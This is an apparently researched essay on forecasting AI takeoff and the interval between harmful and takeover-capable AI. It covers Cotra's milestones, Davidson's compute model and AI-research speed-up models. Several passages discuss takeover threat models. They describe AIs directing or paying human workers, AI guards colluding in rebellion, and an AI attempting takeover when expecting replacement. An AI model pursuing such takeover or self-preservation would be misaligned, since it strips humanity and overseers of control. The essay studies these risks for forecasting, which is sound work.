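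AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also bring about its own end, so anyone worried about extinction has good reason to track self-sufficiency. The milestone is less suited to tracking when AI could take control. Cotra grants that AI might take over and stay in charge while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Self-sufficiency also doesn't guarantee that AI would win a conflict with humans. The thought experiment removes humans without a fight, but in a real conflict they could bomb the power stations.

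### Cotra's six milestones

In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra measures automation by how much output a sector would lose if its human workers disappeared. Farming would lose 100%, because nobody would operate the machines. Farmers would also lose well over 90% of their yields without machines, but the machines still cannot farm alone.

A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce something by themselves, however little. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow it down more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner can do no better than accept the computer's moves.

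Cotra applies this scale to AI research and to AI production, meaning everything needed to make and run AI, including chips, factories and power stations.

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI could make some progress with no human researchers. Cotra expects this within a couple of years. | Machines could just about make and run AI with no human workers, which is close to bare self-sufficiency. |
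| Parity | Research would suffer more from losing the AI than from losing the people. This might take another couple of years. | The supply chain would suffer more from losing the AI than from losing the people. |
| Supremacy | Human researchers would slow the work down. This would follow within another year. | Human workers would slow the work down, and AI could easily take over the world. |

The research steps add up to about five years. The last step is short because AI companies at parity would have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. Cotra would not be very surprised if AI had already reached adequacy in research. This would be hard to tell, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it.

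Cotra expects the AI at the end of this process to learn new skills from far less data than today's systems need, including how to operate robots and make chips. Progress in production would then depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. By the time AI reached supremacy in production, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and she writes that a takeover would be "trivial". Because AI could win long before a takeover became trivial, this milestone works better as a latest date for the takeover threshold than as a best guess.

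The choice between such milestones can affect a forecast more than any disagreement about the pace of research. Cotra estimates that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median forecast of how long it will take to arrive, for someone who expects it within a few years.

### How soon AI could do without human workers

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI will be self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in *Asterisk* magazine. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks it will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

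Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world have taken longer to spread than people expected. Six years before the debate, he reported on Starship's pavement delivery robots, which worked well and needed no obvious breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving cars could handle 99% of cases a decade ago, but took years more to become a reliable service. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities and the 100 million or a billion cheap, durable ones he thinks could replace people.

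He doubts that such a prototype is close, partly because human hands are hard to match. They have many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors to collect training data for this kind of touch. Other sensors might make up for that, as lidar does in self-driving cars. Cotra suspects that software limits today's humanoids more than hardware does. If she is right, better AI could make existing designs useful quite suddenly. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

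Repair may be a harder problem. A human body heals and can work for decades, but a robot that has to go back to the factory every week is not worth buying. Lee therefore expects businesses to keep choosing simple machines that do 95% to 99% of a job, with a person to load and fix them. Businesses seeking profit could then automate nearly everything and still leave AI dependent on people for the rest. Cotra responds that general-purpose robots will learn the leftover tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

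They also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on those tasks by then, since chips are scarce and making more of them is profitable. AI might also become good enough at learning by trial and error to work out the rest. Lee's example matters less if AI works beside the experts for years before replacing them. But he questions how much chipmakers would gain from automating the remaining jobs, and a small gain would weaken their incentive to train AI on them.

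AI might also bypass humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in a laboratory to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that smart enough AI would probably find a route like this, but thinks it could take decades to develop. The likelihood depends on how fast superintelligence could invent radically new technology, and trends in robotics offer little evidence about that.

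Lee and Cotra would both change their minds if humanoid robots improved much faster or slower than they expect. Lee would take low production of humanoids as a sign that people remained essential, even if other robots were getting better. Cotra would also take specialised machines into account, and wants someone to map which steps in making chips and generating power still need a human.

### How many robots factories could build

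In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a 2026 report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The closest thing to a hard limit is the supply of precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, manufacturers could build about 500,000 robots a year.

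The report then supposes that robots become useful enough to cause a huge surge in demand at the end of 2027. New factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. By the end of 2030, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year looks clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million looks plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

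If output then doubled every year, the total built would pass 100 million, the low end of Lee's range, around the end of 2033 if output started at 10 million a year, or in mid-2036 if it started at 1.5 million. That is six to eight and a half years after the surge began, a little sooner than Lee's 10 to 20 years. Factory capacity therefore does not rule out Cotra's forecast. A bigger risk to her forecast is that robots good enough to cause the surge could take another decade to arrive.

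The number of working robots depends on how long each one lasts as well as how many are made. If each lasted only a week, making 10 million a year would keep fewer than 200,000 working. The estimates are also for a fairly simple robot without very dexterous hands. Each hand of Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (the motorised parts that move joints), and Denain and Rivière think that designs this complex could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. But they assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help to build more robots. Superintelligent AI running the factories might expand production considerably faster.

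### Takeover while people still do the physical work

AI could rely on people for physical work before it had enough robots to do it. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes all the important decisions and directs people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before AI became fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people would refuse to take part.

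Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI would need to keep running. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough to support millions of robots. Lee puts the number far higher, perhaps in the tens of millions, because the work is spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its tasks, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she would like researchers to track how that number falls. Once it reached the thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could keep AI running through a takeover.

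But AI might not have to win these workers over. Bales points out that AI systems could become rich and pay people to work for them. Miners and electricians already keep AI running without thinking of themselves as its allies, and many might carry on for the same pay after a change of government. People who command AI would have to acquire even less to take over, since a head of state or company already has staff, property and legal authority. Self-sufficiency is therefore too late a threshold for these kinds of takeover.

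### What everyone else has

The AI Futures Project defines TED-AI and ASI by comparison with the present day, so that the definitions depend only on the AI. Whether an AI could take over also depends on its opposition. Carlsmith observes that somewhat weaker AIs will already have changed the world by the time the first superintelligence arrives, for example by improving cybersecurity and monitoring newer models. Rival companies may also have systems that are nearly as good, so an AI that could defeat the armies of 2026 might lose to a competitor's AI that is three months behind it.

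Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that a single AI could overpower everyone if progress were extremely fast, but thinks the work of other AIs might prevent this. He is less hopeful about avoiding what he calls *global vulnerability*, in which humanity stays in charge only because people actively restrict AIs' options or because the AIs choose not to seize power. If AIs guard other AIs, people could lose control when the guards join a rebellion, or when each system separately stops taking orders. Karnofsky responds similarly in Cold Takes to the hope that a balance of power would protect people, arguing that if AIs cooperate, what matters is their total number and resources compared with those of humans.

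However, Carlsmith notes that AIs with different goals would have to share the gains from cooperating, and might do better under a deal that left some people with real power. Bales adds that humans could ally with some AI systems against others. An AI facing such retaliation might prefer to trade rather than use force.

Some sceptics think that no single agent will be the best at everything a takeover requires. Hacking, military strategy, engineering and persuasion are different skills, and no human leads in all of them. If specialised AIs likewise outperform general ones, an AI that tries to take over will face opponents that are better than it at each part of the job. On this view, the danger comes from one agent pulling far ahead of the rest, and general progress in AI does not bring that danger closer. This is a good argument against expecting a lone AI to win, but it applies less to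 a team of specialised AIs, or to a government that owns such a team.

Automation reduces how capable AI must be to disempower humanity. Breaking into an army's command network achieves little if soldiers can refuse the orders, but much more if the network controls drones. The same AI might therefore be able to disempower people in a country that has automated its factories and armed forces, but not in one that still staffs them with people.

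A failed takeover attempt could again raise the level of capability an AI needs to succeed. An AI that expected a stronger rival to replace it might try despite poor odds, and the damage would probably push governments to tighten security and watch other systems more closely. An AI that could have succeeded a year earlier might then fail, so the takeover threshold could move further away even while AI kept improving.

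## Davidson's compute-centric model of takeoff speed

The Full Takeoff Model estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do a fifth of the world's mental work to being able to do all of it. Davidson (2023) presents the model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its median estimate is about three years. AI that enables mass harm and AI that could disempower humanity may not arrive at either of these points, so the three-year figure is only part of an estimate of the time between the two.

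The calculation estimates the time between the two thresholds by dividing the gap in effective compute between them by the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run.

### What 20% and 100% mean

Davidson weights each cognitive task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include everything people could do remotely, as well as the mental part of physical jobs. A plumber's cognitive tasks include inspecting a leak and choosing what to do next, but not turning the wrench.

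AI could "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and organisations that prioritised the necessary changes could make them within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for every worker it would replace. A task can meet this definition before any workers have been replaced. AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy, and at 100% it could replace all human cognitive output.

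### The distance from 20% to 100%

The estimate begins with the *training requirement*, the amount of computation enough to train a fully automating AI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's median is 10^36 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. He adapted this figure from Cotra's earlier comparison of AI training with biological processes such as the learning a brain does over a lifetime. The largest training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so full automation was about 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) away. Davidson thought that even a 300-fold scale-up would not bring AI to the 20% mark, which left at most 9 OOMs between 20% and 100%.

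Several rough comparisons narrow this down:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would carry AI from 20% to 100%, which suggests 5 OOMs.
- When researchers extrapolated the scores of GPT models, some language benchmarks fell about 4 OOMs before others. Real jobs vary more than benchmarks do, so the gap for the economy should be larger.
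- Among humans, a brain that is 10% bigger goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolates "heroically" to a brain ten times as big, which gives about 120 points. An AI model ten times as big needs about 100 times the training compute, so this suggests only 2 OOMs.
- Automating half of a job can be nearly as hard as automating all of it, because somebody has to fit the AI into the rest of the work. This also suggests a smaller gap.

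The brain comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, although AI is far better at some tasks than at others. Davidson's best guess is that AI reaches the 20% mark at 10^32 FLOP and the 100% mark at 10^36, a gap of 4 OOMs, but anything from 1 to 8 seems plausible to him. The gap is wider if full automation is harder. The full *Takeoff speeds report* puts it at 2 to 3 OOMs if full automation requires only 10^30 FLOP of training, and at 5 to 6 if it requires 10^38 or more.

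### How fast people can cross it

Effective compute in the largest training run is software efficiency times FLOP per dollar times dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Davidson assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to the value of AI when it could automate about 6% of tasks, and that spending then rises much faster. The table gives his central guesses for growth after that point, excluding any help from AI. The rates are continuously compounded, so 230% a year equals 1 OOM a year.

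| What grows | Rate per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Chips available worldwide | 22% | 3 years |
| Share of those chips in the largest training run | 75%, until it reaches a cap | 11 months |
| FLOP per dollar | About 23%, rising slowly towards 88% | 3 years at first |
| Software efficiency | 31% | 2.2 years |

The rates sum to about 150%, or nearly 0.7 OOMs a year. Once developers can no longer raise their share of the world's chips, the pace drops to about 0.4 OOMs a year. Crossing 4 OOMs would then take around eight years.

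The *Takeoff speeds report* calls these numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". To estimate the growth in chips, for example, Davidson looked at how fast countries expanded munitions production in the Second World War (mostly 20% to 45% a year) and how long a chip factory takes to build.

### How research turns into progress

To predict improvements in software and hardware, Davidson uses what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. "Endogenous" means that progress depends on research effort inside the model, and "semi" that progress peters out unless the effort keeps growing. The standard equation is:

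dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

- A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of software or the FLOP per dollar of hardware.
- dA/dt is how fast A rises over time, t.
- R is the research effort at that moment, in money or in researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the units.
- λ (lambda) captures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.7, they make it only 1.6 times as fast, because they duplicate work or wait for one another.
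- φ (phi) captures how past discoveries affect new ones. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in A takes more effort than the last.

Total effort, Q, is the sum of R^λ over all the years so far. Solving the equation shows that A is proportional to Q^r, where r = 1/(1 − φ), so each doubling of total effort doubles the technology r times.

Davidson estimates r from past data. Between 2006 and 2022, total spending on hardware research grew by 5.4% a year and the performance of graphics chips per dollar by 28%, so r was about 5.2. For software, the best evidence came from image recognition, where efficiency grew by 52% a year and research effort by perhaps 20%, giving an r of about 2.5. Davidson halves this to 1.25, arguing that researchers improve fastest at tasks they can already measure, and nobody can yet measure progress towards full automation. The simulations use values from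 0.8 to 5.

In the equation, AI adds to R. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the model is three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines human labour, capital and the work of AI systems. As effective compute grows, AI can do more research tasks, and the extra research increases effective compute further.

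Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks in a research project. The human researchers can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles output if AI keeps pace. Unlimited AI labour on the automated half raises output further, but the human half limits the gain. If x is the share of tasks AI performs, output grows by a factor between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3. The factor is at most about 2 when AI performs 20% of tasks, 2 to 8 at 50%, and 4 to 64 at 75%. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late in takeoff.

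### Three years, with a wide spread

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from his ranges. The table compares the simulation results with those of simpler versions of the calculation.

| Version | Median or central estimate, 20% to 100% | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum, no help from AI | 8 years | – |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 years | – |
| Full model, best-guess inputs | 5 years | – |
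| Simulations | 2.9 years | 0.8 to 12.5 years |
| Simulations, lower training requirement | 1.7 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |
| Davidson's overall judgement | 3 years | 0.3 to 20 years |

The simulated median is shorter than the best guess of five years for two reasons. Davidson excluded combinations of inputs that implied AI was already automating a noticeable part of the economy in 2022, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work, in which case AI would already be speeding up its own development when it reached the 20% mark. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly longer median, 3.6 years.

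The training requirement matters more than any other input. Takeoff is faster with a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, because AI has fewer orders of magnitude to cross and developers still have plenty of room to claim a larger share of the world's chips. Under this lower requirement, Davidson himself gives about a 40% chance that takeoff lasts less than one year, 70% less than three years, and 90% less than ten.

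Davidson expects superintelligence less than a year after full automation. In one of his examples, 20,000 software researchers initially double the efficiency of AI algorithms every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumes that by the time of full automation, the next doubling would be 100 times as hard and take 4 million researcher-years. But a developer who had trained the AI with 10^32 FLOP could run 100 million copies on a tenth of the same computing power, and they would finish the work in a few weeks. The estimate could be too short if the copies had to wait for long experiments or training runs, though Davidson still expects less than a year in that case.

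### From takeoff to the interval

Davidson does not say where the harm threshold falls or give a number for the takeover threshold. His model can calculate when AI could automate 30% of research, but he lists "AI kills us all if it's not aligned" among the milestones it cannot predict.

Suppose the harm threshold lies k OOMs below the 20% mark, the takeover threshold lies m OOMs above the 100% mark, and effective compute grows by g OOMs a year. Then:

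interval = (k + 4 + m) / g

Crossing 4 OOMs in three years means that g averages 1.33 OOMs per year. If k and m are both 1, the interval is 6 / 1.33, or 4.5 years. The next table varies k and m while keeping g at 1.33. A negative m means that the takeover threshold comes before full automation.

| | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 2.3 years | 3.0 years | 3.8 years | 4.5 years |
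| k = 1 | 3.0 years | 3.8 years | 4.5 years | 5.3 years |
| k = 2 | 3.8 years | 4.5 years | 5.3 years | 6.0 years |
| k = 3 | 4.5 years | 5.3 years | 6.0 years | 6.8 years |

Davidson's views give some basis for choosing m. He thinks that AI able to replace all human cognitive output could very likely disempower humanity permanently. He also expects AI to be able to do at least 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could do so. On the model's scale, 85% lies about 0.7 OOMs below full automation, so his view implies an m between −0.7 and 0. Someone who thinks takeover requires superintelligence would choose a positive m. If takeover requires robots and factories, m alone is not enough, because building them takes years as well as effective compute. Those years must be added to the formula's result.

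k is harder to pin down. In the model's code, AI cannot automate anything until it is within 2 OOMs of the 20% mark, which would make 2 a natural maximum. But Davidson doubts that part of the code. He suspects that the stretch from about 1% to 20% is at least as long as the one from 20% to 100%. So if AI can help with a weapon when it can do only 1% of ordinary work, k could be 4 or more.

The figure of 1.33 for g also combines numbers from different versions of the model. The gap of 4 OOMs is Davidson's best guess, but the three years come from simulations with a median gap of 3.3 OOMs. If both numbers come from the simulations, g is about 1.1 and the interval in the example is 4.7 years. If both come from the best-guess run, in which crossing the gap takes five years, g is 0.8 and the interval is 7.5 years.

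A bigger problem is that g rises during takeoff. At the start, when people still do most of the research, g is about 0.7, so an OOM takes 17 months. After full automation, if efficiency doubles every month, an OOM takes a little over three months. An OOM before the 20% mark therefore adds about five times as much to the interval as one after the 100% mark, but the formula counts them equally. It gives 5.3 years both for k = 3 with m = 0 and for k = 0 with m = 3. When g rises, the first case takes about 7.3 years and the second about 3.8. The interval is therefore more sensitive to the position of the harm threshold than the formula implies. In the original example the errors roughly cancel, and the interval is 4.7 years instead of 4.5.

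### How the 2023 inputs have held up

Davidson expected spending on the largest training run to grow about 400-fold between 2022 and 2030. Combined with his hardware forecast, this implies that training computation grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Epoch AI's figure for leading language models since 2020 is 0.7 OOMs a year. The difference is even greater for software. Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubled every two and a half years before the wake-up, or 0.12 OOMs a year, while Epoch AI's best guess is 1 OOM a year.

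In a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called the model's wake-up date of about 2034 far too conservative. He wasn't sure whether the wake-up had already happened, and suggested that it was a gradual process which the model represents as a single date for convenience.

In published reruns of the model, inputs that favor faster progress bring full automation forward by years. Lowering the median training requirement to 10^31 FLOP moves the median date of full automation from 2043 to late 2033. Using the unhalved r of 2.5 for software brings it forward by about three years. Letting AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer, as reasoning models now do, brings full automation forward by about five years in the best-guess scenario.

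A rough calculation places the AI of mid-2026 on Davidson's scale. Fivefold annual growth for four years would have taken the largest training run from 3 × 10^24 to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. To convert this into FLOP with 2020 algorithms, it has to be multiplied by six years of software progress, and the result depends heavily on the rate of that progress. The last column is based on software continuing to improve at the same rate and physical compute growing by 0.7 OOMs a year. Its first two rows use Davidson's figure of three years to get from 20% to 100%.

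| Software progress | Largest run, with 2020 algorithms | Position relative to the 20% mark | Years to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2.5 years | 10^28 FLOP | 4 OOMs below | 8 |
| Doubles every year | 10^29 FLOP | 3 OOMs below | 6 |
| Tenfold every year | 2 × 10^33 FLOP | 1.3 OOMs above | 1.6 |

The last column gives the interval if AI also reached the harm threshold in mid-2026, a plausible date, and if the takeover threshold is full automation. The interval varies fivefold depending on which published rate of software progress is used. The top row looks too slow, because measured progress has been much faster than Davidson assumed. The bottom row may be too fast, because it assumes that a tenfold gain on tasks AI can already do also cuts the compute needed for full automation tenfold. Davidson doubted this when he halved r. Checking which row is right would require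 knowing what share of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate today, which he concedes is hard to measure.

OpenAI's measurements of its own models point towards faster progress. On 22 November 2026, the company published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since each further tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by a smaller amount.

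If the old relationship between effective compute and loss still held, g would have risen at least sevenfold. No company can expand its data centres that fast, so either better algorithms and data explain most of the change or the relationship has shifted. Less than a year of results from one company, on one kind of text, is too little evidence to establish a new value of g. But even doubling g, from 1.7 to 3.4 OOMs per year, would shorten an interval of 6 OOMs from 42 months to 21 months.

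### Letting investment respond

The Full Takeoff Model assumes how much investors will spend but does not model whether they would want to spend that much. Davidson admits to "hacky assumptions" here. If AI companies struggled to profit from their products, they might be unable to pay for the next training run, and takeoff would take longer.

Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025) calculates investment instead of assuming it. A hypothetical planner divides the economy's output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Investment in AI raises effective compute, which automates more tasks and raises output, leaving more to invest. Building quickly costs extra, and energy can limit growth. Users can also make the planner unsure how much compute automation requires, which would tend to reduce early investment.

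This better explains why spending might speed up or stall, but a planner who looks after everyone may invest differently from companies racing each other. Like the older model, *GATE* reduces progress in algorithms to a single number, leaves out data, and has AI work through a fixed list of tasks. Because it does not separate manual tasks from cognitive ones, it cannot show whether AI could run a power station or only plan its maintenance. Its milestones are also shares of tasks, so a forecaster using it to estimate the interval would still have to choose k and m.

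### Whether 20% is a sensible place to start

Davidson calls the 20% mark fairly arbitrary. He thinks AI might reach 5% through one or two isolated successes, such as driving, and that by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. Alexander remarked in 2023 that a three-year takeoff would worry him less if he were sure AI couldn't already do 20% of jobs.

This matters less for the interval than it seems, because the interval starts at the harm threshold. Moving the middle milestone to 10% would lengthen one part of the distance and shorten another by the same amount. The 20% mark causes a less obvious problem, because the code calculates every lower milestone from the gap between 20% and 100%. If new evidence raised the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP but left the estimate for the 20% mark unchanged, the code would spread out the lower milestones too, and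 the 6% wake-up would arrive more than two years sooner. Evidence that the hardest tasks need more compute is not a good reason to think the easy ones need less. A forecaster should therefore estimate k from evidence about weapons and hacking, not from the model's curve.

New tasks that AI cannot do may also emerge, in which case automating everything people did in 2020 would still leave some work for humans. The *Takeoff speeds report* treats new tasks as new uses of old ones that AI cannot yet do. This leaves the mathematics unchanged, but the forecaster has to guess what work will exist at the end of takeoff before using the model to predict when takeoff will end.

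### Bottlenecks

Critics also doubt that AI labour can speed up research as much as the model implies. Alexander compares the problem to taking the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even with the Romans' full cooperation, someone with the plans would first have to build up the coal, oil, steel, aluminium, plastics and microchip industries. AI research similarly depends on chip factories and months-long training runs, and 100 million brilliant programmers might spend most of their time waiting for them.

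The model includes some of this. With unlimited AI labour but no additional equipment, Davidson guesses that hardware research would go about 100 times faster and the economy would grow only about sixfold. Alexander found it hard to choose settings that prevented an explosion in software progress. One way was to assume that extra researchers add almost nothing, which he thinks doesn't fit what economists observe. The model's "conservative" preset also prevented the explosion. He adds that nobody has ever had 100 million disembodied workers, so past economies may be a poor guide.

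If the sceptics are right, takeoff lasts longer. With the 2023 inputs it lasts much longer, at 12 years in the full model with no help from AI. At the recent pace of 1.7 OOMs a year, however, 4 OOMs take less than two and a half years even without any speedup from AI. The interval would then be long only if bottlenecks slowed progress below its current rate. This could happen once a training run uses about a tenth of the world's computing power, which Davidson thinks is the most a single run could use. Developers would then have to wait for more and better chips.

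Takeoff could also be faster than the model predicts. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of sudden takeoff, think someone may discover a form of AI that works far better than today's. OOMs of compute would then be a poor guide to how close the takeover threshold was. Davidson puts the chance of a jump near human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress at about 6%.

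### Automatable and automated

Companies could take years to start using AI for work it can already do, because they have to reorganise, satisfy regulators and win over customers. The model leaves out these delays, and critics conclude that its dates are too early. The delays do slow takeoff somewhat, because AI can speed up research only if people use it for research. Davidson lengthens his estimates by about 30% to account for this. He doesn't expect large delays in AI research or chip production, where there are fewer regulations and few customers to reassure.

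The objection is much weaker for the takeover threshold, which depends on what AI could do. An AI that intended to seize power would not wait for companies to finish reorganising. If adoption is slow, anyone who waits for AI to show up in the economic statistics before preparing for a takeover might start too late. Davidson expects the time from AI *actually* adding $10 trillion a year to the economy to AI that could kill everyone to be many years shorter than the model implies, and possibly negative.

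## Models of AI speeding up its own research

In Davidson's model, takeoff gets faster as AI takes over research from people. Newer models focus on that change, following a single AI company as its systems take over coding, then the choice of experiments, and finally all of its research. If AI speeds up its own development enough, the last part of the interval could pass in months even if the first part took years.

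### How long each doubling takes

If a company makes as much progress in six months with AI as it would in a year without it, its *research speed-up* is two. Better AI raises the research speed-up, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more research than the one before.

A ratio, b, shows which effect is stronger. It is the time that one doubling of the research speed-up takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took. Progress accelerates if b is below 1 and slows down if b is above 1. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take this many months in total:

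T × (1 − b^n) / (1 − b)

The table starts every case with a doubling of six months, a figure chosen only for illustration. (When b is exactly 1, the total is simply n × T.)

| Doublings | Research speed-up, relative to the start | b = 0.7 | b = 1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4 | 10 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| 3 | 8 | 13 months | 18 months | 22 months |
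| 5 | 32 | 17 months | 30 months | 45 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 19 months | 5 years | 13 years |

The cases are hard to tell apart at first, differing by only three months after two doublings. But the last five doublings take less than three months in total at b = 0.7, and more than nine years at b = 1.2. In this model, research at b = 0.7 becomes infinitely fast in month 20, which is impossible, so a realistic model also needs a ceiling.

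In the simplest models, each doubling of the research speed-up takes the same number of OOMs of software progress. At b = 1, software therefore improves by a constant number of OOMs a year, and AI that does all the research only sustains that pace. With each doubling, the pace rises by 43% at b = 0.7 and falls by 17% at b = 1.2.

The ratio b is related to Davidson's r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the research it does each month. The next doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, done twice as fast, so b = 2^(1/r − 1). Davidson's 2023 estimate of r was 1.25, which gives b = 0.87. He reached it by halving an initial estimate of 2.5, which gives b = 0.66. Both values of b are below 1, so each doubling takes less time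 than the last. However, this calculation ignores the chips that researchers need for experiments.

### Coding, research taste and full automation

The AI Futures Model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), which the AI Futures Project defines as AI that, using at most 5% of a company's computing power, could do as much coding by itself as the company's human coders could do without AI. Forecasters estimate when AC will arrive by extrapolating trends such as the length of the tasks AI can do.

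In the next stage, AI improves at *research taste*, meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Automated Coders can quickly write the code for an experiment, but somebody still has to decide which experiments to run on the company's limited supply of chips. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an Automated Coder whose research taste also matches that of the best human researcher, so a company that has one no longer needs human researchers.

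This stage is shorter if AI already has good research taste when AC arrives, if its taste improves quickly, or if faster coding greatly speeds up research as a whole. Faster coding would not help much if experiments were already using every chip.

In the last stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The first milestone is the Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR), which is defined much like superintelligence (ASI) but for AI research alone. It is twice as far ahead of the company's best human researcher as that researcher is ahead of the median one. The model then converts research skill into the general abilities that define TED-AI and ASI. The stage ends as AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

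Research taste matters most in this last stage. Once chips limit the number of experiments, coding faster adds little, but choosing better experiments still gets more out of each one. The forecasters therefore ask whether improvements in taste could make the doublings speed up with no further help from coding or new chips. They call this a *taste-only singularity*. The condition for it has the same form as before:

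b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves, and m measures how quickly AI's research taste improves. Acceleration requires m to be larger than β. With Eli Lifland's median parameters in December 2025, β was 0.315 and m was 0.248, which gives b = 1.2. Taste would have had to improve about 27% faster to bring b down to 1.

### Results from December 2025

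Lifland's parameters gave a 26% chance that ASI would arrive within a year of AC, and a 43% chance that it would arrive within three years. In the other 57% of simulated runs, ASI took longer or never arrived. The median b was 1.2, but doublings sped up in 38% of runs, and b was below 0.7 in 17%.

Takeoff can be quick even when b is above 1, because b leaves out two sources of progress in the full model: the company keeps acquiring chips, and automated coding still helps somewhat. The forecasters think growth in computing power is probably the main reason their model rarely produces a takeoff that stalls.

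The new model predicts a slower takeoff than the one Lifland and his colleagues built for *AI 2027*, their April 2025 scenario. Lifland says on AXRP that the scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. The takeoff model behind it divided that progress into milestones, such as the step from a superhuman coder (similar to AC but somewhat more demanding) to a SAR. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then divided by the research speed-up they expected at that point. If a step would take people four years and AI sped up research tenfold throughout, it would take just under five months.

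That model held computing power fixed and used values of r between 1.56 and 2.77, which put b at about 0.7 (between 0.64 and 0.78). The AI Futures Project now considers this estimate of r crude, because it worked backwards from a guess about how long people would need for the first step. The newer estimate is based on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various past measures. Most of the change in b appears to come from this newer estimate, in which research taste improves more slowly.

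The new model gave a 38% chance that takeoff would be at least as fast as the old model's median, so the 2025 scenario's pace remained a serious possibility. The share of runs in which b was below 1 was also 38%, but this is a coincidence.

### Changes in the summer and autumn of 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added an explicit simulation of training runs to its forecasting model. A company often has to train a new AI model to benefit from a better algorithm, and the previous version of the forecasting model left out the time this takes. If AI could find the next doubling in two weeks but a training run took two months, the training run would limit the speed of progress. The change made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, suspects that the forecasting model still omits other delays of this kind.

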